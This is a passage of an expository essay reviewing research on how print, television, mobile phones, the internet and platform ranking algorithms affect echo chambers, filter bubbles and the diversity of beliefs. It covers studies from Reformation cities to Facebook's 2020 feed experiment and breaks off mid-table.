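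Printing made neighbouring cities less alike in religion. In 1517 the German-speaking cities were all officially Catholic, so official faith did not vary and F_ST, the share of variation that lies between cities, was undefined. By 1530 about a third had adopted the Reformation. If every resident had followed their city's official faith, all the variation would have been between cities and F_ST would have been 1. Each Protestant city also had more in common with distant Protestant cities than before.

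Rubin's data cover the public decisions of cities, often made by councils and princes, and not the private beliefs of individuals, which were surely more mixed. Rubin quotes the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, who argued that print encouraged people to side silently with "causes whose advocates could not be found in any one parish". Aude Faure, who doubted the Eucharist in 1318, could not have learned from a pamphlet that others doubted it too.

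### Cable television in Indian villages

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, followed households in 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during that time. They compared these villages with the others, which either had cable throughout or never got it.

After cable arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. They also reported more say in household decisions and had fewer children. On these measures, 45% to 70% of the difference between rural and urban areas disappeared within two years. Many of the most popular programmes were soap operas about city families, in which the women were often educated and worked outside the home.

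The villages clearly became more like the cities, but it is harder to say whether villagers also came to disagree more among themselves. A fall in support for wife-beating would have created disagreement where almost every woman had accepted it, but might have reduced disagreement where opinion had already split. Some women may also have learned from television which answer an educated interviewer would approve of, though the fall in births is harder to explain that way.

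Jensen and Oster argue that attitudes were not already changing faster in the villages about to get cable. But the results depend on only 21 villages, and a cable operator may have chosen them because residents were becoming more interested in city life.

### Radio and television in Javanese villages

Before 1993, most Indonesians could receive only one television station, which was government-run. Ten years later there were 11 national channels, but mountains blocked some of them in many places. In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, Olken (2009) used these differences in reception to compare villages within the same district, drawing on over 600 villages on the island of Java. Outside two unusual subdistricts, which Olken excluded, the number of channels a village could receive was largely unrelated to its characteristics in 1990.

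For each extra channel, people spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio. Villages also had about 7% fewer social groups for each one, such as neighbourhood associations and savings clubs, and the typical adult took part in about 4% fewer kinds of group. Visits between friends did not rise to make up for this. Religious groups, most of which met to study the Koran, showed no clear decline.

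Trust fell as well. On average, 25% of villagers said people in general can be trusted, and each extra channel lowered this share by 3.6 percentage points. Trust in people from the same village fell by 5.3 points, while trust in the immediate neighbourhood hardly changed. Olken also compared rural areas across Indonesia before and after private television began. Each new channel reduced the chance that a person took part in any social organisation by 2.4 points.

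Trust in the government and in the president fell by similar amounts. But the study cannot show whether villagers' opinions became more varied or more like those in the cities, because Olken measured neither. It does show that people spent more time on national programmes, which viewers in thousands of other villages were also watching, and less time in groups with their neighbours. A neighbour's unusual opinion, which no national channel would broadcast, had fewer chances to reach anyone, and a count of available channels would miss that loss.

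### Mobile phones and the internet

The mobile internet has since reached places that printed books and television hardly touched. In *Shifting the Value of Norms*, García-Hombrados, Pérez-Parra and Ciacci (2025) studied its spread through Nigeria, where 3G, the first widespread form of fast mobile internet, reached different areas in different years. They compared changes in areas that gained 3G with changes over the same period in areas that did not.

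Girls born in a village that already had 3G were less likely to undergo female genital mutilation, the partial or total removal of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. Their likelihood was 2.3 percentage points lower, a fall of about 14% from the average. The effect came mainly from rural areas, and adult support for the practice fell too.

Many Nigerian families believe that female genital cutting discourages sex before marriage, and 3G internet made such sex less shameful. 3G had no effect on cutting where people justified it on other grounds, such as hygiene or religion. Online campaigns against cutting do not seem to explain the decline. People can therefore abandon a custom without hearing an argument against it if something else weakens their reason for it.

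The families already differed on this custom before the internet arrived. In most of the communities surveyed, fewer than half of the girls and women had undergone the procedure. The average in the study was about 16%, so a fall of 2.3 percentage points made Nigerians slightly more alike, reducing variation from about 0.14 to 0.12.

Ordinary phone calls can also change attitudes. *Mobile Phones and Gender Norms* (Chung, Gonzalez and Mobariz, 2026) combines survey answers from 54,236 Afghans between 2006 and 2013 with the locations of the largest operator's phone towers. Lightning damages towers and slows their construction, so the study uses lightning intensity to separate the effect of the towers from other differences between districts in the same province. In districts with no towers, lightning was unrelated to attitudes, which supports the method.

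More towers led to greater support for women's education and employment. Men's views changed most, because women already supported both more strongly, so the gap between the sexes narrowed. Women's support for female leaders also rose, but men's did not, which would have created a gap there. The same medium could therefore reduce disagreement within a district on one topic and increase it on another.

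Very few Afghans had internet access at the time, so most of the new information probably came through conversations. Chung and colleagues think phones may also have made people more willing to admit views they already held. In that case, part of the apparent change in belief was people revealing disagreement they had hidden, as could have happened in a village where doubters kept quiet. They had no data to test this directly.

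Personal contact also seems to explain why villagers with mobile coverage in remote parts of Africa came to trust the government less. According to *The political consequences of Africa's mobile revolution*, they talked regularly to relatives in the cities and heard about economic hardship there. *Mobile Internet access and political outcomes* (Donati, 2023) found that 3G raised turnout in South Africa's 2016 municipal elections by 2 percentage points and cut the ruling party's vote share by 3.

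#### When access changes nothing

Beliefs barely changed in the study with the strongest design. In *Access to Online Information is Not Sex Education*, Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Nordstrom (2026) worked with 1,508 students at four Malawian boarding schools that had no other internet access. They let 301 of them, chosen at random, browse Wikipedia privately for a school year, and compared them with the rest.

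Students with access spent an average of 29 hours on Wikipedia, and the page on sexual intercourse was the most popular. Yet they were no better informed about the risks of pregnancy and HIV than students without access, although Wikipedia had the correct answer to every question the researchers asked. Most students believed that unprotected sex with an infected partner always transmits HIV, when the risk from a single act is below 1%. At the end of the year, fewer than 5% answered any given HIV question correctly. Five to seven years later, when most former students in both groups had smartphones, the figure was still at most 15%.

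Most of the students who were wrong felt certain they were right, so they had no reason to look anything up. When the researchers gave them the facts directly, from a United Nations source, most changed their answers, so mistrust was not the main obstacle. The students could get the information but rarely saw it, because they did not open the pages that contained it or did not read far enough. Other studies have found that the spread of the internet improved basic knowledge of HIV in Africa, so the result may apply mainly to false beliefs that people hold with confidence.

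#### When people already disagree

A new medium can also drive people further apart. Marginal Revolution's *Mobile internet and political polarization* (2021) quotes the abstract of a study by the economist Nikita Melnikov, which used polls of 1,765,114 Americans in 31,499 postal districts between 2008 and 2017. After 3G arrived, Democratic voters became more liberal and Republican voters more conservative. In districts with many voters of both parties, opinion would have become more varied, while Democrats in different districts may have become more alike. Unlike the villagers in the other studies, these Americans were not isolated before 3G arrived, because they already had television and many had home internet.

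### Wider for each person, narrower for the country

A new medium can widen what each person encounters while making different places more alike. In a hypothetical country of 1,000 equal-sized villages, each villager gets 80% of their news from village talk and 20% from a local market, and no two villages share either source. A single national television channel then takes a share of everyone's attention, and the shares for talk and the market shrink in proportion. The table shows the effective number of sources for one villager and for the whole country.

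| Television's share of attention | Effective number for one villager | Effective number for the country |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1,471 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When everyone gives half their attention to television, each villager has a wider range of sources than before, but the country has lost almost all of its variety. At 90%, each villager's range is also narrower than at the start. The figures overstate the original variety, since real villages often passed round the same rumours and heard similar sermons. But they help explain how villagers could feel they were hearing from more of the world while a visiting folklorist complained that every village was becoming the same.

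Printing did not make places more alike in the sixteenth century because many printers worked for rival churches. Indian cable also had many channels, but their most popular programmes presented a similar urban way of life. How alike places become therefore depends on how many people a medium reaches, how many independent producers it has, and how much their messages differ.

### The broadcast period as a baseline

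American television came close to the middle row of the table. In 1970 it was essentially three networks. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, almost half of all Americans watched a network newscast, according to Princeton University's *Book reveals media choice hurts political participation* (2007), an interview with the political scientist Markus Prior.

Many of these viewers had no great interest in politics. In *Post-Broadcast Democracy*, the book the interview discusses, Prior describes television as offering them a bargain in which they got many hours of irresistible moving pictures, including an hour or two of news and politics. The chapter *From Low Choice to High Choice* explains that viewers had only three or four channels, so when the networks scheduled news, people watched it. A viewer in 1970 who disliked the news had to switch the set off or wait, whereas the Malawian students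 could click past a page on HIV.

Cable gave viewers an alternative. Prior reports that by 2005 the average viewer could choose from about 100 channels, and less than a fifth of American households watched a network newscast. The earlier audience figure counts people rather than households, but if we treat the two as comparable, the chance that two random strangers had both watched fell from about 25% (0.5 × 0.5) to 4% (0.2 × 0.2). This decline is solid support for Sunstein's worry about the loss of common experience.

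Prior's own concern is that more choice lets people who like news watch it all day, while people who prefer entertainment can avoid news entirely. The second group then learns less about politics and votes less often. This can polarise elections even if nobody's opinions change. Suppose an electorate has 40 strong partisans and 60 moderates. If 20 moderates lose interest and stay at home, partisans rise from 40% to 50% of voters.

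People often measure online fragmentation against this period, but the worry about fragmentation is older than the web. *The Future of the Mass Audience* (Neuman, 1991) reported on a five-year study of whether new electronic media would break up the mass audience. Neuman conducted the study with planners at the three big networks and other large media companies, whose businesses relied on that audience.

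Americans with hundreds of channels and the web have a far wider range of media than Americans had in 1970, but they share much less of it. The change looks smaller when compared with 1870, when many newspapers were openly partisan. Liberal Currents' *Why We Need a Reconstruction of the Liberal Public Sphere* points out that before broadcasting and the telegraph, newspapers created very local communities, each with its own sense of what people were supposed to believe. Well-informed readers in Ohio and Georgia could have few news stories in common.

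An English villager in 1600 had perhaps two or three independent sources of regional news and shared little of that news with people a hundred miles away. Even a fragmented television audience has more breadth and more in common across distance than that villager did. Since 1970, however, breadth has grown while the shared core has shrunk, so anyone claiming that people are becoming more isolated needs to specify both the starting date and what is being measured.

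The broadcast period is also a poor model of a well-informed public. A viewer with three networks had an effective number of sources of at most three, and fewer in practice because the networks covered many of the same events. If all three ignored a story, most of their viewers had little chance of hearing about it. Americans who watched the same news still argued bitterly over civil rights and the Vietnam War.

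## Choosing company and sources when distance matters less

Print and television brought outside voices to people who still spent most of their time with their neighbours. Telephones, email and the web also let people replace their neighbours with company from elsewhere. In the 1990s many people expected this to create a "global village" where everyone could hear from everyone. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997), in *Electronic Communities*, showed that these connections could instead divide people by interest as thoroughly as mountains had once divided them by place.

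### Limited attention and wide access

Their model has a population of N people, each belonging to one of T types, such as anglers or economists. Each person can reach A people but can attend to only C of them. When contact over a distance is hard, A is small and people communicate with whoever is near. As contact gets easier, A grows towards N, but C hardly changes. In 1996, someone who read a web page every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would have needed over five years to read the pages that one search engine added in a month. Once A exceeds C, people have to choose whom to hear, and they choose according to their tastes.

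To measure the result, the model lists how much each person knows about each topic, from their own knowledge and that of their contacts. If P₁ and P₂ are two people's lists, then

similarity = (P₁ · P₂) / (‖P₁‖ ‖P₂‖)

where the top line multiplies the two lists topic by topic and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. Similarity is 1 if two people know about the same topics in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no topic in common.

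When people have limited attention and even a mild preference for their own type, wider access makes people of different types less alike. If attention were unlimited, full access would give everyone the same information. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson illustrate the effect of this preference with twelve people of three types, each of whom can reach everyone but has only two contacts. Average similarity is 0.69 when people don't care whom they meet, 0.44 when they reserve one contact for their own type, and 0.25 when they reserve both.

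### Two towns of anglers and gardeners

Suppose that two towns each have 50 anglers and 50 gardeners, and everyone keeps 20 contacts. At first, people can meet only others in their own town, and they don't choose contacts by hobby. An angler can meet 49 other anglers and 50 gardeners, so about half of the angler's contacts share the hobby. Then searching both towns takes no effort, and everyone wants contacts who share their hobby. The angler can now choose among 99 other anglers, 49 in the same town and 50 in the other. The table also includes a case in between, in which people find half of their contacts by searching for their hobby and meet the other half in town.

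| How people find contacts | Contacts from own town | Contacts who share the hobby | Similarity of an angler and a gardener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally, at random | 20 | about 10 | 0.995 |
| Half by search, half locally | about 15 | about 15 | 0.57 |
| By free search, with a strong taste for similarity | about 10 | 20 | 0 |

The last column includes each person in their own circle. In the first row, an angler's circle has 11 anglers and 10 gardeners, and a gardener's has 10 anglers and 11 gardeners, so the similarity between the two circles is (11 × 10 + 10 × 11) / (11² + 10²) = 220/221.

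Nobody in this example ends up with fewer contacts, but whether their company became narrower depends on whether we count towns or hobbies. The effective number of towns among an angler's contacts rises from 1 to 2, while the effective number of hobbies falls from 2 to 1. The angler now hears about a flood in the other town but no longer hears about gardening from neighbors.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, people can keep up with only some of the others. Someone who could keep up with all 199 would have no need to choose, though doubling the limit to 40 would change nothing, because there are still enough anglers to fill it. Second, people want company more uniform than their town provides. If they prefer variety, the same search mixes them more. Third, the towns are mixed to begin with. If all the anglers lived in one town and all the gardeners in the other, search could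 not separate them further, and even slight curiosity would bring them together.

Sorting people by hobby also sorts them by politics only if hobby and politics are correlated. If 60% of anglers and 40% of gardeners are conservative, complete separation by hobby produces a political isolation index of just 0.04.

Tastes are fixed in the model, but Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson expect them to narrow as people indulge them. A wine lover, for example, may come to care only about fine burgundies. They add that both people must agree to be in contact. If the best anglers fill their 20 places with one another, beginners cannot reach them, even though nobody dislikes beginners.

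The mathematical appendix to a later version, *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans* (2005), shows that people with very little access mix as widely as people who do not care whom they meet. Villagers often had very little access. In Montaillou, for example, Catholics and Cathars could hardly avoid one another.

### Groups further apart, individuals closer

Groups can drift apart while news travels faster between any two people. Rosenblat and Mobius (2004), in *Getting Closer or Drifting Apart*, imagine people of two types who alternate around a circle. In each period everyone starts four projects, such as a conversation or a research paper. Projects with the four closest neighbours, two of each type, cost nothing. A project with someone of one's own type further away has a cost but may be more rewarding. If π is the probability that it is worth the cost, then

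share of messages that stay within a type = ½(1 + π)

When distant contact is too expensive, π is 0 and half of all messages pass between the types. As distant contact gets cheaper, the share of messages that stay within a type rises towards 1.

In a large population, distant contacts still help news reach a random person sooner, as long as some contact between the types remains. They speed up the whole of the long trip around the circle, while crossing from one type to the other adds only a short wait.

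Rosenblat and Mobius tested the model on economists who co-authored papers in eight leading journals. They estimate that a possible project between American economists who worked more than 200 km apart was about 30% more likely to go ahead in the 1990s than in the 1980s, while a project between economists with dissimilar publication records became about 20% less likely to go ahead. The average chain of co-authors linking two random economists became 7% to 18.5% shorter, even after the researchers allowed for the general growth of co-authorship.

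The finding about dissimilar partners is the weaker one, since for American pairs it is significant at the 10% level at best. Rosenblat and Mobius also saw only the papers that economists published, so they had to assume that the pool of possible partners had not changed. Short chains are also of limited help, because a liberal may learn through them that conservatives are angry but still never hear a conservative explain why.

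### The partisan press

Long before the web, American readers could choose newspapers that shared their politics. CJR's *What 19th-Century Media Can Teach Us About the Future* (2026) reports that the former colonies had 37 newspapers at the end of the Revolutionary War and that the United States had more than 20,000 by 1900, over half of the world's newspapers. Many American papers openly supported a party, so a reader in a town with two papers could choose the one closer to their own views.

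Newspapers were less varied than the number of titles suggests. Editors across the country exchanged papers and copied freely from them, often without credit, because copyright law hardly covered news before 1909. Rival papers could therefore print opposite opinions but the same jokes, poems and reports of distant events.

Editors evidently read other papers, since they filled their own pages with extracts from them. It is much harder to establish whether their subscribers read papers from both parties. Subscription lists record who paid for a paper, but not who borrowed it or heard it read aloud in a tavern, and there were no audience surveys. Some readers may have met the other party's arguments only in extracts chosen by a hostile editor. If the editor also taught them to distrust the other side, they were in an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense. The partisan press is good evidence that selective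 exposure was possible, but we don't know how common it was.

### Online news compared with other media and company

Web logs let researchers measure how much Americans with different politics used different sources. The table gives Gentzkow and Shapiro's final estimates, published in 2011 and based mostly on data collected between 2006 and 2009. The isolation index runs from 0 (no segregation) to 1 (complete segregation).

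| Setting | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 0.018 |
| Cable television news | 0.033 |
| Magazines | 0.047 |
| Local newspapers | 0.048 |
| Online news | 0.075 |
| National newspapers | 0.104 |
| Clubs and other voluntary associations | 0.145 |
| Work | 0.168 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.187 |
| Family | 0.243 |
| People the respondent trusts | 0.303 |
| People the respondent discusses politics with | 0.394 |

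Online news was more segregated than most other media, but much less segregated than face-to-face company. Segregation was highest for trusted people and political discussion partners, whom people probably choose most carefully. The index for all news media combined was 0.051, and Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that it would have been 0.041 without the internet.

The online figure was low partly because most visits went to a few large sites with mixed audiences. In the 2010 draft of the study, four sites received more than half of all visits. Among sites outside the fifty largest, the index was 0.213, but those sites had few visitors. People who used partisan sites also tended to read widely. Visitors to Rush Limbaugh's website were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the *New York Times* site. Someone who read only the *Times* online would have had a more liberal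 news diet than 95% of online news readers.

Gentzkow and Shapiro expected this pattern to last because slanted news was expensive to produce. No computer program could turn a liberal story into a conservative account of the same facts, so each side needed its own writers. Language models have since made this rewriting cheap, though someone still has to report the facts first-hand.

The low figure was also partly due to visits that people had not really chosen. Zuckerman (2010), in *The partisan internet and the wider world*, points out that internet providers often set browsers to open on the Yahoo! or AOL home page. Without Yahoo! News and AOL News, Gentzkow and Shapiro's index rises to 0.113. This is arguably the better figure for testing a model of choice, and it is still below all the figures for face-to-face company in the table. However, the face-to-face figures are based on what people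 believed about their acquaintances' politics.

### The same people online and at home

*The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* avoids this problem by using voter records instead of impressions. The researchers matched about 950,000 American Twitter users to their voter files. For each user, they estimated what share of the 1,000 nearest voters belonged to the user's party, then did the same for the accounts the user followed in early 2023.

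For the median Democrat, 71% of neighbours and 66% of the accounts followed on Twitter were Democrats. For the median Republican, 57% of neighbours and 51% of the accounts followed were Republicans. If everyone else belonged to the opposite party, these medians would give isolation indices of roughly 0.28 among neighbours (0.71 − 0.43) and 0.17 on Twitter (0.66 − 0.49).

These results help explain why the internet has not separated Americans by party as the simplest version of the model would suggest. The model predicts greater separation only where the local population is more mixed than people's tastes, and many American neighbourhoods are already politically sorted. The exceptions are also consistent with the model. Republicans in densely populated areas and Democrats in very sparsely populated ones often have few fellow partisans nearby, and their share of fellow partisans is larger online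 than around their homes. Republicans over 60 were also more isolated on Twitter than at home.

Where people live and which accounts they follow are imperfect measures of whom they talk to and what they read. However, the researchers also surveyed 2,270 people and found that those whose neighbours mostly shared their party tended to have like-minded friends and colleagues too. The matched users were younger, more male and more Democratic than the country, and Twitter has changed a great deal since Elon Musk bought it in 2022.

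### Television and the web

Tracking studies can follow people's news habits more directly. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2022) compared a company's records of television viewing and web browsing by panels of Americans. *TV news top driver of political echo chambers in U.S.* (Berger, 2022) reports that about 17% of Americans got their television news only from left-leaning or only from right-leaning sources, while 4% had such a one-sided diet online. Television viewers were also several times more likely than web users to keep to a partisan diet from one month to the next.

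These percentages are shares of all Americans, including people who read no news online and so could not have a one-sided online diet. If, hypothetically, only a quarter of Americans read online news regularly, 4% of the population would be 16% of the readers. The web data also left out local news, YouTube and browsing on phones, according to PsyPost's *Partisan segregation more prominent among TV audiences than online news audiences* (2022). The study is therefore stronger evidence that one-sided television diets are common than that one-sided online diets are rare.

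*Media Fragmentation Analysis*, one of the researchers' own websites, appears to contradict this. It describes web news as fragmented and segregated, and television, especially the broadcast networks, as a relatively shared environment. Both accounts can be right, because television has the largest shared audience as well as the largest one-sided audiences. Broadcast network viewers watch the same news as millions of people from both parties, while loyal viewers of one partisan cable channel may rarely encounter the other side's version of events.

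*Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) followed readers of a single news publisher and classed their early reading as left- or right-leaning on economics, globalisation and the environment. When the publisher supplied more articles from the opposite side, readers' share of opposing articles rose on all three subjects, and they did not read less from their own side. But the increase came mainly from readers whose diets were already balanced, so the extra articles had the least effect on those with the narrowest diets.

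*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examined six months of activity on one mobile news app and found that the articles the app showed were more diverse than the articles people opened. Some of this gap arises simply because people open far fewer articles than they see. Clicks can also make exposure look narrower than it was, since a reader may take in a headline without opening the story. Experiments on Facebook and X try to separate the reader's taste from the effects of software across a whole platform, which neither study does.

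### Why network studies find more echo chambers

Hartmann, Wang and colleagues examined 129 studies of social media published up to the end of 2023 in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024). They classed 76 as supporting the idea that echo chambers exist, 27 as mixed, and 26 as giving it little or no support. They counted filter bubbles as echo chambers, and hardly any of the studies measured the distrust of outsiders that Nguyen's definition requires. Most of the supporting studies show that like-minded users cluster together.

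Much of the disagreement comes from method. In 85 of the studies, researchers analysed platform data, usually as a network. They typically collect posts, link two users when one follows or retweets the other, and run a program that finds clusters with many links inside them and few between them. If the clusters match political camps, they report an echo chamber. Researchers who survey whole media diets ask about newspapers, television and other sources as well as social media, and they tend to find few people confined to one side.

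The two methods can produce different results for the same person. Suppose a woman follows 60 like-minded accounts and 40 with opposing views. In one month she retweets ten posts, all from her own side, because she passes on what she agrees with. She also watches broadcast news most evenings. A retweet network shows her connected only to her own side, a network of followed accounts shows that 60% of them are like-minded, and a survey of all her news sources shows a still wider mix.

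The choice of action matters even on a single platform. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of the Chinese platform Weibo in which retweeting promoted polarisation while commenting fostered consensus. Many network studies also focus on an election or on groups that formed around a dispute, such as supporters and opponents of vaccination. They leave out users who never posted about the dispute, although these users may be the majority.

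*Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026) covers the 2020 US election. The researchers scored how much each user drew on ideologically distant media in each quarter of the year, excluding quarters with fewer than five usable engagements. Far-left users scored zero in 77.3% of their quarters, compared with 12.5% for far-right users and 9.4% for the more moderate left. Yet several studies in Hartmann and colleagues' review found a small echo chamber effect among Republicans around the 2016 election and none among Democrats. Which side looks more isolated evidently depends on the year, the measure and how researchers define the groups.

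Surveys also have faults, since people may not remember what they read or may claim a more balanced media diet than they have. A simple list of sources also gives a newspaper they glance at once a month the same weight as a channel they watch every night. Even so, people's whole media diets are better evidence of whether most people are isolated, because nobody gets all their information from retweets. Networks are better evidence of how political argument on a platform is organised.

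The count of 76 against 26 is not conclusive. Hartmann and colleagues warn that journals may be more likely to publish positive results. Most of the studies used Twitter or Facebook, which had made data available to researchers, and only seven compared platforms by analysing their data. The research also concentrates on the United States, where the two-party system makes it easy to sort people into camps, and includes little on private messaging or short videos.

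### One-sided diets and almost no news

People with very one-sided news diets are a minority, but they can account for much of the news a country consumes. Hosseinmardi reports in *Don't be too quick to blame social media for America's polarization* that the partisan television audience alone spends more minutes on news than the entire online news audience. Muise and colleagues found that partisan cable audiences grew while the total audience for television news shrank.

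An audience can become more segregated just because some people stop watching. Suppose 50 conservatives and 50 liberals watch a broadcast channel, while 10 more conservatives watch one partisan channel and 10 more liberals watch another. The isolation index is 0.17. If 40 of the broadcast channel's conservatives and 40 of its liberals then give up news, the index, which counts only the remaining viewers, rises to 0.50 even though nobody has switched to a partisan channel.

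Their departure results from choice, just as partisan viewing does. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model applies to any interest, including the preference for entertainment over news that Prior described. People with that preference may have varied media diets that include almost no news, so a study of partisan sources can miss them.

People who avoid the news still hear about politics, much as villagers who could not read heard what their neighbours had learned at the market. But avoiding the news makes them rely more on conversation, and the people with whom Americans discuss politics were the most segregated source that Gentzkow and Shapiro measured.

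## How platforms rank what users see

Users choose whom to follow, but on most large platforms software picks a small share of the available posts, often adds some from accounts they don't follow, and decides the order. Pariser's filter bubble argument is about what this software does.

### How a feed is built

X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in much detail. It released the code for its newest system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In a description updated that May, X (2026) explains what happens when someone opens the "For You" feed.

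The system first collects candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others are from accounts the user doesn't follow. To find the second group, one model turns the user's past activity into a list of numbers, and another does the same for every post. The system measures similarity by multiplying the user's list by each post's list, number by number, and adding up the results. It keeps the posts with the highest totals, then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

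Next, a model with the same architecture as the language model Grok predicts what the user would do with each remaining post. It estimates the chance of a like, a reply, a repost, a click or a long look, and also the chance that the user would mute, block or report the author. The system combines these estimates into one score:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

The system gives positive weights to likes and reposts and negative weights to blocks and reports. It lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from strangers, and shows the highest-scoring posts. The user's next actions are added to the history that the system uses for its next prediction.

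The score rewards engagement, whether or not the user agrees with the post. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post she agrees with and a 1% chance of replying to it. For a post that annoys her, the chances are 1% and 3%. If likes and replies count equally, the agreeable post scores 0.11 and the annoying one 0.04. But according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), a document that accompanied X's 2023 code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. With that weight, the annoying post scores 0.82 and the agreeable one 0.37. The same predictions can therefore fill a feed with allies or with infuriating opponents, depending on the weights.

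X no longer publishes those numbers. Bekavac and Mayer traced a 2025 version of the code, which gathered about 1,700 candidate posts for each feed, and found 13 places where the system depends on something missing from the release. The missing parts include the ranking models and the real values of 30 weights, which are all zero in the published code. The code can also label posts as left, right or neutral and record how many of each a viewer received. Nothing in the release uses these labels for ranking, but outsiders cannot check what X does with the records or whether it keeps them. Pariser complained that users could not inspect the assumptions behind their filters, and they mostly still can't, even though X has published its code.

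### Where a feedback loop could form

Pariser feared that a platform's predictions would influence the clicks on which it based later predictions. Suppose a feed starts with equal numbers of like-minded and opposing posts, and the user clicks on 12% of the like-minded posts and 10% of the opposing ones. If the software makes each new feed match the mix of clicks on the previous one, the ratio of like-minded to opposing posts grows by a fifth each time. After ten rounds, the feed is 86% like-minded, although the user's taste has not changed.

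This happens because the software counts a user's clicks without adjusting for how many posts of each kind it showed. If it divided clicks by posts shown, the rates would stay at 12% and 10%, and a feed that selected posts in proportion to those rates would remain about 55% like-minded. Whether a real feed becomes increasingly one-sided depends on how well its designers correct for what it has already shown, and on whether they include posts whose appeal is uncertain.

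In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated the feedback loop between recommenders and shoppers. Language models played about 5,000 shoppers for office products and nearly 20,000 for toys, each with a profile based on a real customer's Amazon history. In each of 15 rounds, every simulated shopper saw five products and picked one, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on all the picks. They compared two traditional recommenders, which score every product separately, with two generative recommenders. A generative recommender gives each product a code of several parts and recommends a product by writing out its code, much as a language model writes a sentence.

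In most of the comparisons, the lists came to cover fewer categories, and exposure became concentrated on popular products under all four recommenders. With office products, shoppers' lists overlapped more under the two traditional recommenders than under the two generative ones. In the last round, two shoppers' lists shared an average of 22% and 14% of their distinct products under the traditional recommenders, compared with 11% and 6% under the generative ones. For lists of five, 22% means nearly two products in common. With toys, the overlap was much smaller, and one generative recommender ended with the most (about 6%) and the other with the least (about 1%).

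The two generative recommenders narrowed less visibly. In one, ten values of the first and broadest part of the code accounted for 27% of recommendations at the start and 87% at the end, though it still offered some variety within these broad regions. Larger versions of the other model kept more of their codes in use than smaller versions did.

Each simulated shopper saw a narrowing range of products, but popular products made up a growing share of what everyone saw, so the result was closer to a village with one market than to separate bubbles. The speed of the narrowing is weak evidence about real platforms, because the researchers ran each setup only once and did not check the simulated shoppers' choices against real ones. A simulated shopper also had to pick one of the five products, whereas a bored person can close the app or search for something else. The products were office supplies,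 so the simulation did not test whether people stop seeing their political opponents' views. X's feed borrows the architecture of a language model, but it is not a generative recommender in this sense because it scores existing posts.

### Bruns's case against the filter bubble

Bruns argues that real feeds do not work like the loop because users are not so single-minded. People join Facebook to keep up with relatives, colleagues, football and gardening, and posts from all these circles appear in one feed. Bruns calls this context collapse, a term from earlier research, and thinks people like Pariser and Sunstein, who care intensely about politics, overlook it. In a 2016 Pew survey, only 23% of American Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users said that most people in their networks shared their political beliefs. More than a quarter of social media users had blocked or unfriended someone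 over political posts, which they would not have needed to do if software had already hidden the disagreement.

Bruns cites other evidence that supports the same conclusion. A newspaper's analysis before the 2017 German election found that followers of most parties' Facebook pages, but not the far-right AfD's, also met on pages about news, entertainment and sport. People who came across news by accident on social media used more online news sources than people who did not use it. Between 1996 and 2016, polarisation in the United States grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

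Bruns concludes that the important filter is in people's heads. Committed partisans read hostile media, but to learn what their enemies are doing, and a correction from a source they distrust only confirms their suspicions. This resembles Nguyen's account of an echo chamber, although Bruns uses that term for a group whose members prefer to connect with one another and exclude outsiders.

Bruns weakens his argument by defining a filter bubble as a group whose members prefer to communicate with one another, to the exclusion of outsiders. That definition does not mention algorithms, so evidence that such groups are rare does not show what ranking does to a feed. Software can predict clicks without data on anyone's politics, and by 2020 Facebook had a program that estimated users' politics. These points answer Bruns's question about how Facebook's software could favour political allies when a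 user's friends are too mixed for it to identify them. The figures on polarisation are stronger evidence, but they count against the internet as the main cause of polarisation, not against every effect of ranking.

### The Facebook experiment

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) uses Facebook's own logs instead of users' impressions. Academics and Meta, Facebook's owner, collaborated on the project around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say on the analysis.

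The researchers used Facebook's estimate of each user's politics, which runs from 0 (left) to 1 (right). They scored each page and group by averaging the scores of its audience. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative, and the rest as neither. The researchers classified posts by source rather than content, so a baby photo posted by a like-minded cousin counted as like-minded content.

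Between late June and late September 2020, the median American user received 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. The table shows how much users differed.

| Share of a user's content from like-minded sources | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Over 75% | 20.6% |
| 50% to 75% | 30.6% |
| 25% to 50% | 25.6% |
| Under 25% | 23.1% |

About half of users got most of their content from like-minded sources, which suggests that the Pew respondents underestimated how alike their circles were. But only about a fifth came close to living in a bubble, and the share was almost the same among people who used Facebook daily. Only 32.2% of users got a quarter or more of their content from cross-cutting sources. At the median, political posts made up only 6.9% of what users saw, and news made up 6.7%.

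These figures do not show how much of the pattern comes from ranking. A purely chronological feed would also contain mostly like-minded content, because people befriend and follow others who resemble them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence as showing that personalised ranking accounts for some, but not most, of the like-minded content on Facebook.

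To test whether the like-minded content affected people's politics, Nyhan and colleagues changed the feeds of about half of 23,377 consenting users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They moved all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups as far down the feed as they could without leaving some users with almost nothing to see. The other users kept their normal feeds.

| Source of content | Normal feed | Changed feed |
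|---|---|---|
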